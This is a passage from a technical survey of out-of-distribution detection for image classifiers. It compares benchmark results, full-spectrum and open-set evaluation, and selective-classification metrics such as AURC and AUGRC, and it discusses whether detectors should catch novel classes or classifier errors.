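For CIFAR-10, the researchers train a ResNet-18 on the 50,000 training images and set aside 1,000 of the 10,000 test images for tuning, which leaves 9,000 for the test. They then remove 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images and 1,305 scene images from the OOD data because these show known classes.

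Many detectors have adjustable settings, such as *k* in the nearest-neighbour distance. The researchers pick the setting with the highest AUROC on the 1,000 ID images and another 1,000 images from 20 Tiny ImageNet classes that do not appear in the test. This avoids tuning on test data, a common fault in earlier work. Methods that train on OOD examples may use only the classes in the last column, which are also kept out of the test. In OpenOOD's first version, some training and test classes overlapped, so a method could learn to recognise the supposedly unknown classes.

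The researchers repeat the training three times and report the average and the spread. On ImageNet-1K, however, they run each method only once and use a publicly available ResNet-50 for post-hoc detectors, so small differences there are harder to interpret. The main results are the average AUROC over the near-OOD sets, the average AUROC over the far-OOD sets, and the classifier's accuracy on ID images.

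Each near-OOD group includes a dataset from the same source as the ID data. For example, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both come from the larger Tiny Images collection, so their pictures differ in content but hardly in style. Without such a dataset, a detector could score well by detecting only changes in style, even if it missed every unfamiliar object.

### No method wins everywhere

The table compares the AUROC, in percent, of the maximum softmax probability and four other methods. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by a constant before the softmax. ReAct caps unusually large values in the embedding. ASH removes a large share of the values in a late layer and simplifies the rest before computing a score. Outlier Exposure trains the classifier to spread its probability evenly over the known classes for OOD training images.

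| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-200, near | ImageNet-200, far | ImageNet-1K, near | ImageNet-1K, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 88.03 | 90.73 | 83.34 | 90.13 | 76.02 | 85.23 |
| Temperature scaling | 88.09 | 90.97 | 83.69 | 90.82 | 77.14 | 87.56 |
| ReAct | 87.11 | 90.42 | 81.87 | 92.31 | 77.38 | 93.67 |
| ASH | 75.27 | 78.49 | 82.38 | 93.90 | 78.17 | 95.74 |
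| Outlier Exposure | 94.82 | 96.00 | 84.84 | 89.02 | – | – |

ASH has the best far-OOD result of any post-hoc method on ImageNet-1K, more than ten points above the softmax score, but on CIFAR-10 it is twelve points below the softmax score. Testing ASH on only one of these datasets would make it look like either a large advance or a failure, depending on the dataset.

The two tests also use different networks, and ASH is sensitive to the choice of network, but the larger network cannot fully explain its success on ImageNet. ImageNet-200 uses a ResNet-18, as CIFAR-10 does, and the same OOD sets as ImageNet-1K, and ASH still leads by nearly four points on far-OOD images there.

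Of the methods with results on all four ID data sets, only temperature scaling beats the softmax score in every near-OOD and far-OOD comparison. Its gains are modest, from 0.06 to 2.3 points, and the smallest is well within the variation between training runs. An engineer who can't predict what kind of data will arrive might still reasonably prefer it to a method that gains ten points on one benchmark and loses twelve on another.

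Changing the classifier's training can help as much as changing the score. AugMix, which trains on images blended with altered copies of themselves, raised the near-OOD AUROC of ASH on ImageNet-1K from 78.2% to 82.2%, the best result in the study, but raised that of the softmax score by only 1.5 points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that varied training images make a network rely less on incidental patterns, which OOD images may share with familiar ones.

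Zhang and colleagues first posted the study in June 2023 and last revised it in December 2024, so its tables are not a current ranking. Researchers can submit newer methods to OpenOOD's leaderboard, *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023). The benchmark has changed less. GitPedia's *OpenOOD* (2026), an automatic copy made in June 2026 of the project's code page, still lists version 1.5 as the latest release, though the project has added methods and another set of shifted images.

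### Full-spectrum detection

The standard tests leave out images of known classes in unfamiliar forms, such as a blurred dog. Full-spectrum detection adds these images to the in-distribution (ID) side, so a detector has to accept them while still flagging unknown classes.

The ten invented inputs from the first section show the effect. Without the blurred dog, the five ID and four OOD inputs make 20 pairs. The detector orders 19 correctly, for an AUROC of 95%. Adding the blurred dog as an ID input lowers this to the earlier figure of 87.5%, because the blurred dog looks more unfamiliar than the wolf and the fox.

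For ImageNet-1K, Zhang and colleagues add three kinds of shifted images. ImageNet-C contains photographs with 15 types of corruption, such as blur and noise, at five levels of severity. ImageNet-R contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of known classes. ImageNet-V2 contains new photographs collected in much the same way as the originals. The OOD images stay the same.

The near-OOD AUROC of most methods fell by more than ten points. For the maximum softmax probability, near-OOD AUROC fell from 76.0% to 60.8% and far-OOD AUROC from 85.2% to 72.3%. MOS, a method that first sorts classes into broader groups, had the smallest near-OOD drop, from 72.9% to 66.2%.

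These averages hide how badly the softmax score does on the shifted images. AUROC over a mixed set of ID images is the average of the AUROCs for its parts, weighted by their size. The test has 45,000 ordinary ID images and about 50,000 shifted ones, so if *A* is the AUROC for the shifted images alone,

$$60.8 = \frac{45 \times 76.0 + 50 \times A}{95}$$

This gives *A* ≈ 47%, slightly worse than chance. More often than not, the detector rates a distorted picture of a known class as less familiar than a clean picture of an unknown one.

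Modern detectors separate ImageNet-R renditions from ordinary ID images better than they separate unknown classes, even when the renditions and unknown classes are similarly far from the training data. Yang and colleagues found this using ImageNet-OOD, their collection of unknown classes in the style of ImageNet. They used a separate network to measure how far each image lay from its closest ImageNet-1K image, then compared groups of images at similar distances. Much of what the detectors pick up therefore seems to be a change of style.

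*Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* proposed a score called SEM that tries to subtract the style. It assumes that an image's features consist of a content part $x_s$ and a style part $x_n$ that vary independently, so that $p(x) = p(x_s)\,p(x_n)$. Rearranging gives a measure of familiarity that depends only on content:

$$\log p(x_s) = \log p(x) - \log p(x_n)$$

The first term on the right comes from the network's final features, which mix content and style. The second comes from the averages and standard deviations of the first layer's outputs, which mostly reflect style. A digit from a house number would get both a low $p(x)$ and a low $p(x_n)$ from a network trained on handwritten digits, and the two should roughly cancel.

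SEM clearly beat earlier scores on the paper's own three benchmarks. But when *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* tested it on unknown classes from similar collections of photographs, it averaged an AUROC of 42%, compared with 89% for the maximum softmax probability. Subtracting the style evidently removed or distorted information needed for detection.

The problem has persisted. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) applied the same changes, such as a change in the weather, to both ID and OOD images, and some existing detectors fell to an AUROC of about 50%. Its own method follows the shift by keeping separate running averages for ID and OOD inputs, but it needs a stream that contains both. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) found that, among methods that only adjust a trained network's internal values, a variant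 of ASH performed best on full-spectrum ImageNet tests.

### Open-set recognition

OOD benchmarks usually take unknown images from another data set. Researchers in open-set recognition, an older field with nearly the same goal, often split a single data set instead, for example by training on six CIFAR-10 classes and using the other four as the unknown classes in testing. The known and unknown images then share a style, which isolates the semantic shift, but the task is small and artificial.

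Zhang and colleagues borrow their formal objective from this field. A detector should minimise the open-space risk, which is

$$R = \frac{\text{share of OOD inputs accepted}}{\text{share of OOD inputs accepted} + \text{share of ID inputs accepted}}$$

On the ten invented inputs, a threshold of 0.50 makes the detector accept one of four OOD inputs and five of six ID inputs, so the risk is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.83), or about 0.23. At a threshold of 0.33 it accepts no OOD inputs and the risk is zero, but a detector that accepted one dog and rejected everything else would also have zero risk. The measure hardly penalises false alarms, which is a good reason to report AUROC instead, as Zhang and colleagues do.

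*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, published in the 2025 volume of the *International Journal of Computer Vision*, tested methods from each field on the other's benchmarks. It used six OOD test sets for CIFAR-10 and four open-set tests, and averaged AUROC over five training runs.

| Training and score | OOD benchmarks | Open-set benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, maximum softmax probability | 93.4 | 88.9 |
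| Ordinary training, maximum logit | 94.4 | 90.3 |
| Ordinary training, energy | 94.5 | 90.3 |
| Outlier Exposure, maximum softmax probability | 98.6 | 93.2 |

Methods that did well on one kind of benchmark tended to do well on the other. This supports treating the two fields as one and suggests that a method's success on OOD benchmarks does not come entirely from differences in style.

The agreement has limits. Outlier Exposure was the clear winner on small benchmarks, but it did worse than ordinary training when the researchers used larger tests that separate known from unknown classes more carefully. One of these tests splits 200 bird species and grades the unknown ones by how many visual attributes they share with known species. Averaged over four such data sets, ordinary training with the maximum logit reached 84.1%, while Outlier Exposure reached 80.8% or 71.1%, depending on which OOD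 images it trained on.

### Whether the classifier was right

The main objection to the label rule is that it ignores the classifier's answer. Abstaining on the blurred dog prevents an error if the classifier would classify it as a cat, but discards a correct answer if it would classify it as a dog. A test based on this rule counts both abstentions as false alarms.

These cases are common in full-spectrum detection. The ImageNet-1K classifier labels 54.4% of the ID images correctly, compared with 76.2% in the standard test. The same weighted average as before puts its accuracy on the shifted images at about 35%. A detector with a perfect full-spectrum score would accept nearly all of the other 65%, which the classifier would then mislabel.

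Some researchers therefore want detectors to catch at least some covariate shift. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) argues that shifts range from harmless corruption to artefacts that make the task impossible, and that a system should discard its predictions in the worst cases. In medical imaging, privacy rules and the difficulty of collecting images often prevent developers from covering every artefact in training. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) grades OpenOOD's detectors on how well they catch covariate shift, whereas full-spectrum detection rewards them for not flagging it.

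*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* offers a compromise called outlier-aware accuracy. A decision counts as correct if the detector accepts an image that the classifier labels correctly, or rejects an OOD image, including one with covariate shift, that the classifier labels wrongly. Averaged over thresholds, the maximum softmax probability scored 0.661, the maximum logit 0.658 and energy 0.655. The maximum logit had beaten the maximum softmax probability by three AUROC points at detecting corrupted images and by six at detecting renditions, but that lead disappeared when the metric also considered whether the classifier was right.

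Defenders of the label rule reply that such measures mix the detector's quality with the classifier's. Zhang and colleagues want a benchmark that is "agnostic to classifiers and post-processors", and they report the classifier's accuracy separately. In their view, a mislabelled drawing of a dog is a failure to generalise, and the remedy is a better classifier. Their results give this some support, since they show that recognition of shifted images and detection of unknown classes can improve together. In the full-spectrum test, AugMix raised accuracy from 54.4% to 57.5% and the near-OOD AUROC of one post-hoc detector, SHE, from 61.2% to 69.7%.

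The reply is convincing if the goal is to compare methods for finding new classes, but it is less help to a hospital whose classifier mislabels most images from a new scanner. Even with AugMix, more than 40% of the ID images in the full-spectrum test received a wrong label. Until a better classifier exists, the hospital has good reason to want a detector that flags mislabeled images.

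## The view that a detector should catch the classifier's errors

A wrong diagnosis can do the same harm whether the image shows an unknown disease or a known one, so some researchers judge a detector by how many of the classifier's mistakes it catches. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) defines a classifier's scope as the inputs it labels correctly and argues that a detector should reject everything outside that scope. *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Averly and Chao, 2023) proposes the same target under the name "model-specific OOD detection".

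Under this definition the cat-and-dog classifier should still abstain on the wolf. It should abstain on a dog, blurred or sharp, only if it would label the dog "cat". The definition therefore differs from full-spectrum detection only on misclassified images of known classes.

### What a perfect OOD detector misses

Guérin and colleagues argue that the boundary between ID and OOD is often arbitrary, whereas a predicted label is either right or wrong. When they brightened CIFAR-10 test images in steps, a network's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, 55.2% and then 37.9%, with no obvious point at which the images became OOD.

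They also simulated a perfect OOD detector by giving it the true ID and OOD labels, and counted how many of the classifier's errors it caught. The tests paired three ID data sets with unknown classes, altered images and images designed to fool a network. In at least half of the tests with unknown classes, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the errors, all of them on ordinary ID images. It missed a larger share in the other tests, where it also rejected many images that the classifier had labelled correctly.

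The share of errors that a perfect OOD detector misses depends heavily on how common OOD inputs are. In the earlier example, 50 of 1,000 inputs were OOD and the classifier mislabelled 57 of the other 950. A perfect detector would catch the 50 but miss the 57, which is more than half of all the errors.

Averly and Chao used images with covariate shift to compare an ordinary ResNet-50 with a version of CLIP, a model trained on a very diverse collection of images. They set each threshold on the softmax score to accept 95% of ordinary ID images. The table gives percentages.

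| Shifted images | ResNet-50: labelled correctly | ResNet-50: accepted | CLIP: labelled correctly | CLIP: accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New photographs (ImageNet-V2) | 72.4 | 93.9 | 59.5 | 95.4 |
| Sketches | 24.1 | 65.7 | 35.5 | 78.4 |
| Renditions (ImageNet-R) | 36.2 | 71.6 | 60.6 | 92.3 |
| Deceptive photographs (ImageNet-A) | 0.0 | 81.5 | 22.8 | 89.5 |

Accepting every rendition would let through wrong labels for 39% of them with CLIP, and rejecting every rendition would throw away correct labels for the other 61%. A test that rewarded rejection would also rate CLIP below ResNet-50 on renditions, although CLIP labels far more of them correctly. (ResNet-50 scores zero on the last row because the creators of ImageNet-A collected images that fool it.)

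More accurate classifiers do not always accept more shifted images. In the same study, a vision transformer labelled 44% of the renditions correctly, more than ResNet-50, but its detector accepted only 54%. The acceptance rate alone is therefore a poor measure of whether a detector accepts the right images.

The choice of target can also change how detectors rank, as Guérin and colleagues found when they compared six detectors on catching OOD inputs and on catching errors. One of the six draws boxes around the training embeddings and rejects anything outside them. It caught the largest share of errors but was not the best at catching OOD images. When the researchers left out training images that the classifier had mislabelled, the share of errors caught by a simplified version of this detector rose from 75% to 77%, while the share of its rejections that were errors stayed at 68%.

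### Selective classification

Selective classification is the study of abstention as a way to avoid errors. A selective classifier returns a label only if its confidence reaches a threshold. Its coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and its selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Lowering the coverage usually lowers the risk, because a useful confidence score tends to be lower on inputs the classifier gets wrong.

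A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage for every threshold. The area under it, AURC, summarises the curve in one number, and lower is better. The figures given earlier for silent failures in medical imaging are AURCs. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2025) calls AURC the foremost metric for selective classifiers.

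Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) show in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that AURC can favour the worse of two systems. This happens in an invented example with ten photographs. Classifier A makes two errors, in its most and least confident answers. Classifier B makes three errors, in its fourth, fifth and sixth most confident answers.

| Coverage | A: errors accepted | A: selective risk | B: errors accepted | B: selective risk |
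|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 100% | 0 | 0% |
| 20% | 1 | 50% | 0 | 0% |
| 30% | 1 | 33.3% | 0 | 0% |
| 40% | 1 | 25% | 1 | 25% |
| 50% | 1 | 20% | 2 | 40% |
| 60% | 1 | 16.7% | 3 | 50% |
| 70% | 1 | 14.3% | 3 | 42.9% |
| 80% | 1 | 12.5% | 3 | 37.5% |
| 90% | 1 | 11.1% | 3 | 33.3% |
| 100% | 2 | 20% | 3 | 30% |

A makes fewer errors than B and also ranks them better. If we pair each correct answer with each wrong one, the correct answer has the higher confidence in 50% of A's pairs and 43% of B's. But B appears better by AURC, the average of the selective risk over the ten rows, which is 30.3% for A and 25.9% for B.

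A's AURC is high because its most confident answer is wrong. That error puts the selective risk at 100% in the first row, 50% in the second and 33.3% in the third. It adds 29.3 points to the AURC, while the error at the bottom adds only 1.

Traub and colleagues replace selective risk with generalised risk, which divides the accepted errors by all inputs, including the rejected ones. A's first row then becomes 10% instead of 100%. The averages become 11% for A and 18% for B, so A is now ahead. They call the area under this new curve AUGRC. For a classifier with accuracy *a*, it is

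$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC}_f)\,a\,(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

Here $\text{AUROC}_f$ is the probability that a correct answer has higher confidence than a wrong one. The formula gives 10% for A and 16.5% for B, slightly below the averages because it describes a continuous curve instead of ten steps. The second term would remain even if the confidence score ranked every error last. Raising either accuracy or $\text{AUROC}_f$ always lowers AUGRC, but does not always lower AURC.

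Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six real data sets, and switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of them. On CIFAR-10, one method had a better AURC than another that was more accurate and better at ranking its errors. The second method made 446 errors, but a few very confident ones had a large effect on its AURC. The images behind those few errors were ambiguous or mislabelled, so AURC may penalise a classifier for disagreeing with a faulty label.

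AURC's emphasis on confident errors is still reasonable for a system that answers only its easiest cases. At 30% coverage, B makes no errors, while one in three of A's answers is wrong. Traub and colleagues suggest measuring only part of the AUGRC when an application rules out some levels of coverage. Researchers have not settled on a metric, and *ECUAS$_n$* (2026) proposes another family of metrics for systems that report their uncertainty.

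### Why one score seldom serves both purposes

A classifier can make an error because an input lies between two known classes or because it belongs to none of them. A photograph of a dog that looks a bit like a cat produces two similar logits, which lower the maximum softmax probability, but its embedding may be close to those of many training examples. A texture may have an embedding far from those of all the training examples and still produce one dominant logit.

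Averly and Chao tested five scores on both kinds of input, including two not yet described here, ViM and GradNorm. ViM combines the energy score with a measure of how much of the embedding lies outside the main directions of the training embeddings. GradNorm measures how much training on an input would change the final layer's weights. The table shows the percentage of images that each score wrongly accepted with a ResNet-50, at a threshold that accepts 95% of correctly labelled ID images.

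| Score | Mislabelled ID images | Textures | Unknown plants and animals | Unknown classes similar to known ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 61.7 | 45.1 | 29.6 | 65.2 |
| Maximum logit | 70.7 | 36.3 | 26.8 | 69.4 |
| Energy | 74.9 | 37.8 | 32.5 | 72.3 |
| ViM | 78.7 | 9.1 | 55.5 | 72.4 |
| GradNorm | 89.6 | 29.3 | 23.7 | 76.5 |

ViM accepted only 9% of the textures but 79% of the mislabelled ID images. GradNorm was the best at catching unknown plants and animals but the worst at catching errors. The softmax score caught the most errors with all six classifiers in the study, though it still accepted about 60% or more of them.

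Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, likewise found that the softmax score was the best method overall at catching errors across many kinds of shift. This old baseline's success here is less surprising than its poor performance on OOD benchmarks, since training pushes the softmax to separate the known classes.

Traub and colleagues' results show a similar reversal. On ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, the softmax score had a better AUGRC than the maximum logit, 0.49% against 0.56%. When the test also included unknown classes from CIFAR-100, the maximum logit did slightly better, 16.3% against 16.6%.

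Detectors are harder to judge on shifted images of known classes, because they can either reject images the classifier labelled correctly or accept images it mislabelled. With the same ResNet-50 and the same threshold rule, the softmax score accepted 86% of the correctly labelled renditions and 34% of the mislabelled ones, while the maximum logit accepted 51% and 5%. Averly and Chao rank the softmax score first here using F1, which balances the share of accepted labels that are right against the share of right labels that the detector accepts.

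A user who worries mainly about errors might choose differently. Out of 1,000 renditions, the softmax score would accept about 311 correct labels and 218 wrong ones, and the maximum logit about 185 and 32. If the penalty is 10 for an error and 1 for an abstention, as in the earlier example, the totals are about 2,651 for the softmax score and 1,103 for the maximum logit. This shows that an operating point with a high F1 can have a very high total penalty, but not that the maximum logit is the better score, because a stricter threshold would narrow the gap.

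Averly and Chao also found that the softmax score does poorly on unknown classes partly because of how the threshold is usually set. OOD benchmarks often require a detector to accept 95% of all ID images, including those the classifier mislabels, which tend to have low softmax probabilities. Accepting them requires a lower threshold, which also lets in more OOD images. When Averly and Chao required the detector to accept 95% of only the correctly labelled images, the share of texture images that the softmax score accepted fell from 66% to 45%. GradNorm's share fell only from 32% to 29%, because it barely separates correctly labelled images from mislabelled ones.

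### A rule with two terms

If one score can't do both jobs, a system can combine two. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* extends selective classification to unknown classes and covariate shift. Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues (2024), in *Plugin Estimators for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Detection*, derive the best way to combine confidence with a measure of novelty when the OOD inputs come from unknown classes or other foreign sources. Their objective, in slightly different notation, adds up three kinds of loss:

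$$L = w_{\text{err}}\,P_{\text{in}}(\text{wrong and accepted}) + w_{\text{abs}}\,P_{\text{in}}(\text{rejected}) + w_{\text{out}}\,P_{\text{out}}(\text{accepted})$$

$P_{\text{in}}$ and $P_{\text{out}}$ are probabilities for ID and OOD inputs, and the weights depend on how bad each outcome is and how often OOD inputs occur.

For a single input *x*, let *p* be the true probability of the most likely class, assuming that *x* is ID. Answering adds $w_{\text{err}}P_{\text{in}}(x)(1-p) + w_{\text{out}}P_{\text{out}}(x)$ to the total loss, and abstaining adds $w_{\text{abs}}P_{\text{in}}(x)$. The system should abstain when answering adds more. Dividing both sides by $P_{\text{in}}(x)$ gives the optimal rule:

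$$\text{abstain if } \quad w_{\text{err}}\,(1-p) + w_{\text{out}}\,\frac{P_{\text{out}}(x)}{P_{\text{in}}(x)} > w_{\text{abs}}$$

The first term is large when the classifier is unsure which known class is right. The second contains the density ratio, which is large when inputs like *x* are much more common among OOD inputs than ID ones. Setting $w_{\text{out}} = 0$ gives Chow's rule, and setting $w_{\text{err}} = 0$ gives pure OOD detection.

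Suppose again that 5% of inputs are OOD, an error has a loss of 10 and an abstention has a loss of 1. Accepting an OOD input then has a loss 9 higher than rejecting it. The weights are 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 for an ID error, 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 for an ID abstention and 0.05 × 9 = 0.45 for an accepted OOD input. Dividing all three by 0.95 gives 10, 1 and 0.47, so the system should abstain when the two terms add up to more than 1. The density ratios below are invented.

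| Photograph | Probability of top class | Density ratio | First term | Second term | Sum | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dog | 98.2% | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.23 | Answer |
| Cat and dog together | 50% | 0.5 | 5.00 | 0.24 | 5.24 | Abstain |
| Blurred dog | 97% | 1 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.77 | Answer |
| Wolf | 99% | 4 | 0.10 | 1.89 | 1.99 | Abstain |

No threshold on confidence alone could reject the wolf and accept the two dogs. Narasimhan and colleagues point out that the optimal rule amounts to a confidence threshold that is higher for less familiar inputs. They also show that the maximum softmax probability can lead to arbitrarily bad decisions and that the maximum logit can also fail, because neither contains any information about $P_{\text{out}}$.

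In practice nobody knows the density ratio, so the researchers substituted an ordinary OOD score for it. One score they tried is the sum of the absolute values in the embedding. The other is the residual, the part of the embedding outside the main directions of the training data. They compared their rule with SIRC, an earlier method that multiplies a confidence score by a function of an OOD score instead of adding the two terms.

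Half of the test images were ID and half OOD, and accepting an OOD image counted three times as much as an ID error. The table shows the area under the resulting risk-coverage curve, in percent, averaged over five OOD test sets for CIFAR-100 and eight for ImageNet. Lower is better.

| Method | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 34.0 | 23.3 |
| Maximum logit | 32.2 | 23.4 |
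| Energy | 32.2 | 24.1 |
| SIRC with embedding sum | 32.3 | 23.2 |
| SIRC with residual | 31.5 | 20.9 |
| New rule with embedding sum | 27.5 | 27.3 |
| New rule with residual | 27.1 | 20.8 |

On CIFAR-100, the new rule clearly helps, whichever OOD score it uses. On ImageNet, the version with the residual has the best result on five of the eight test sets but does worse than the softmax score alone on the other three, and on average it ties with SIRC. The version with the embedding sum does worse than the softmax score alone on all eight.

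So the rule is optimal only if its inputs are accurate. Narasimhan and colleagues prove a bound on the extra loss, and the bound grows with the errors in the two estimates. A poor density ratio can evidently do more harm than leaving it out. Their metric also divides by the number of accepted inputs, as AURC does, so a few confident errors may have influenced these rankings. They trained another version on unlabelled OOD images, and it often did best when the test images came from the same source.

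### When the target changes with the classifier

The main objection to counting errors is that detectors for different classifiers then face different tests. In the previous section's example, one classifier mislabelled 50 of 1,000 photographs and another mislabelled 200. Suppose the first classifier's confidence score is no better than chance at finding its errors. The second makes the same 50 errors plus 150 others, and gives those 150 lower confidence than any other photograph. The $\text{AUROC}_f$ rises from 50% to 87.5%, because three quarters of the errors are now easy to find. By this figure alone, the second system looks much better, even though its classifier is less accurate.

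Jaeger and colleagues respond to this objection by scoring the classifier and the detector together. They used AURC, but AUGRC shows the effect more clearly. It is 2.5% for the first system and 4% for the second, so the extra errors count against the second system even though it detects them easily. A hospital choosing between two complete systems needs this comparison.

A combined score is less useful to a researcher who wants to know which detector is better. The first system, with 95% accuracy and a useless confidence score, has the same AUGRC as a system with 90% accuracy and an $\text{AUROC}_f$ of 78%. From the AUGRC alone, the researcher cannot tell that the second system has a much better detector.

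Whether a classifier makes an error also depends partly on luck. If noise has made a photograph of a dog unrecognisable, a classifier with two classes may still guess "dog" about half the time. A detector is then penalised for rejecting the lucky guesses, although nothing in the image distinguishes them from the unlucky ones. This is a much smaller problem with a thousand classes.

If OOD is defined by the list of labels, the same inputs count as OOD for every classifier, but detection results still depend on the classifier. Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski (2023), in *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable*, tested three variations of the same kinds of network and found that ordinary OOD metrics were unstable across them. Detectors use the network's embeddings and logits, which differ between variations even when the test images are the same.

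The simple solution for post-hoc detectors is to run them all on the same trained classifier. They then have the same errors to catch, so any difference in AUGRC comes from the ranking. Averly and Chao did this and left out ReAct because it can change the classifier's predictions, and therefore the errors to catch. Methods that retrain the classifier cannot be compared on a shared set of errors, so a researcher comparing them should report accuracy and $\text{AUROC}_f$ alongside the combined score.

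## The view that a classifier's own outputs cannot reveal novelty

The two previous views disagree about which inputs a detector should catch, but both assume that a classifier's logits or embeddings contain enough information to catch them. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reject this assumption for classifiers trained only on ID classes. They argue this more fully in an extended version, *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*.

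A detector should identify inputs that come from a different distribution than the training data. Embedding scores such as the Mahalanobis distance instead measure how far an input's embedding lies from the training embeddings, and logit scores such as the maximum softmax probability measure how unsure the classifier is about which known label to give. An aeroplane shown to a cat-and-dog classifier may have a distant embedding and an uncertain label, so both kinds of score work. But it may also share enough features with one of the two animals to get an ordinary embedding and a confident label, so both fail.

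### Features the classifier never learned

Training a network to tell the known classes apart does little to make it learn features that distinguish those classes from anything else. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the aeroplane, cat and truck classes of CIFAR-10, and it labelled 95% of images from these classes correctly. But when they showed it dogs, the embeddings overlapped almost entirely with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 53.7%. Fur and legs are enough to tell a cat from a truck, so the network could classify the images correctly without learning how cats differ from dogs.

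No score computed from embeddings or logits can separate two images that have the same embedding. To measure how often this happens in larger networks, Li and colleagues took four networks trained on ImageNet-1K and three OOD sets: ImageNet-OOD, textures, and the plants and animals of iNaturalist. For each combination, they trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, on embeddings labelled ID or OOD, and tested it on other images from the same two sources. Even with these labels, which an ordinary detector never gets, the oracle made errors on the harder OOD sets. Li and colleagues call the oracle's shortfall from a perfect AUROC "irreducible error".

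The Mahalanobis distance did much worse than the oracle, partly because it adds up differences along every direction of the embedding, including those that don't help distinguish novel inputs from familiar ones. Suppose an embedding has 512 independent features, each with a variance of 1. An ordinary dog's squared distance from the dog average is then about 512, give or take 32. A wolf that differs from dogs by 3 units along one feature, and is otherwise typical, scores about 521, which is within the normal range for dogs. If the distance used only that feature, the squared distance would average 10 for such wolves and 1 for dogs.

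Li and colleagues tested how much such a selection would help. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, to the ID and OOD embeddings together. They kept the first 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever gave the best result, and the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 points on average. For the two vision transformers, this nearly closed the gap to the oracle.

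However, the best directions differed between OOD sets. With one of the transformers, the 32 directions that helped most with ImageNet-OOD made the detector considerably worse at catching textures and iNaturalist images. An engineer who does not know what kind of OOD input will arrive cannot know which directions to select.

### Doubt about the label

Another problem with logit scores is that a classifier can be unsure how to label an image that isn't novel, such as the earlier photograph of a cat and a dog together. Many ImageNet photographs also show several known objects. When Li and colleagues used only these photographs as the ID data, logit scores separated them from ImageNet-OOD images with an AUROC of about 60%. The same scores were close to chance at detecting pictures of striped patterns, which the classifiers often labelled confidently.

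*When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) found that when networks were trained on partly mislabelled data, the ID images they misclassified with low confidence had energy scores in the same range as OOD images.

Across 14 pretrained networks and the same three OOD sets, the softmax score accepted 66.5% of OOD images on average, at a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images. The researchers also tested a model that decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs based on image captions, logit scores accepted at least 95% of the pairs. This is weaker evidence because SNLI uses the same three labels as the model's training data, so accepting these pairs is correct under the label rule.

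### Remedies that Li and colleagues tested

Outlier exposure, which adds OOD images to the classifier's training, improved detection on most test sets with new classes when CIFAR-10 was the in-distribution data. It did not help detect handwritten digits, which look very different from the training outliers. It also reduced the classifier's accuracy on shifted images of known classes by more than 10%.

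Adding a class for "anything else" seems more direct, since it gives the classifier a correct answer for a novel input, but the classifier can still miss novel inputs that resemble a known class. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network recognised bottles and cans as OOD, but was much less accurate on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups or skyscrapers.

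Another approach measures epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty about which model is right given limited training data, usually in the hope that it grows with distance from that data. Li and colleagues object that this uncertainty shrinks as the ID training set grows, even though OOD inputs remain just as possible. When they estimated it in the final layer of a classifier for aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, more training data reduced the uncertainty and made detection worse.

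They extend the objection to ensembles, which use disagreement among several trained networks to detect novelty, but this experiment does not test ensembles. With enough data, a fixed embedding may have only one good final layer. Whole networks have more freedom, so several could agree on every ID image and still disagree about a wolf.

Combining an embedding score with a logit score helped some networks detect textures but had no clear advantage on ImageNet-OOD or iNaturalist. Detection improved more consistently with network size, though slowly. The largest network was a version of DINOv2 trained on a huge collection of unlabelled images, and with it the oracle still fell more than 5 points short on ImageNet-OOD. The best of six ordinary scores did worse than the oracle at every network size.

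### The probability that an input is OOD

Li and colleagues recommend developing methods that estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. If π is the share of inputs that are OOD, Bayes' rule gives the odds as

$$\frac{P(\text{OOD}\mid x)}{P(\text{ID}\mid x)} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{P_{\text{out}}(x)}{P_{\text{in}}(x)}$$

The last fraction is the density ratio in Narasimhan and colleagues' rule. A generative model of the training data estimates only its denominator, so Li and colleagues do not consider such models a solution.

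In their one-dimensional example, ID inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and OOD inputs follow an identical curve centred on 2. A detector based on $P_{\text{in}}$ flags an input at −3 because it is rare among ID inputs. But such an input is about 3,000 times rarer among OOD inputs, so it is almost certainly ID. Ranking inputs by low ID density gives an AUROC of 85.5%, while ranking them by the density ratio gives 92.1%. Zhang and Wischik likewise argue in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* that the likelihood ratio is the principled score.

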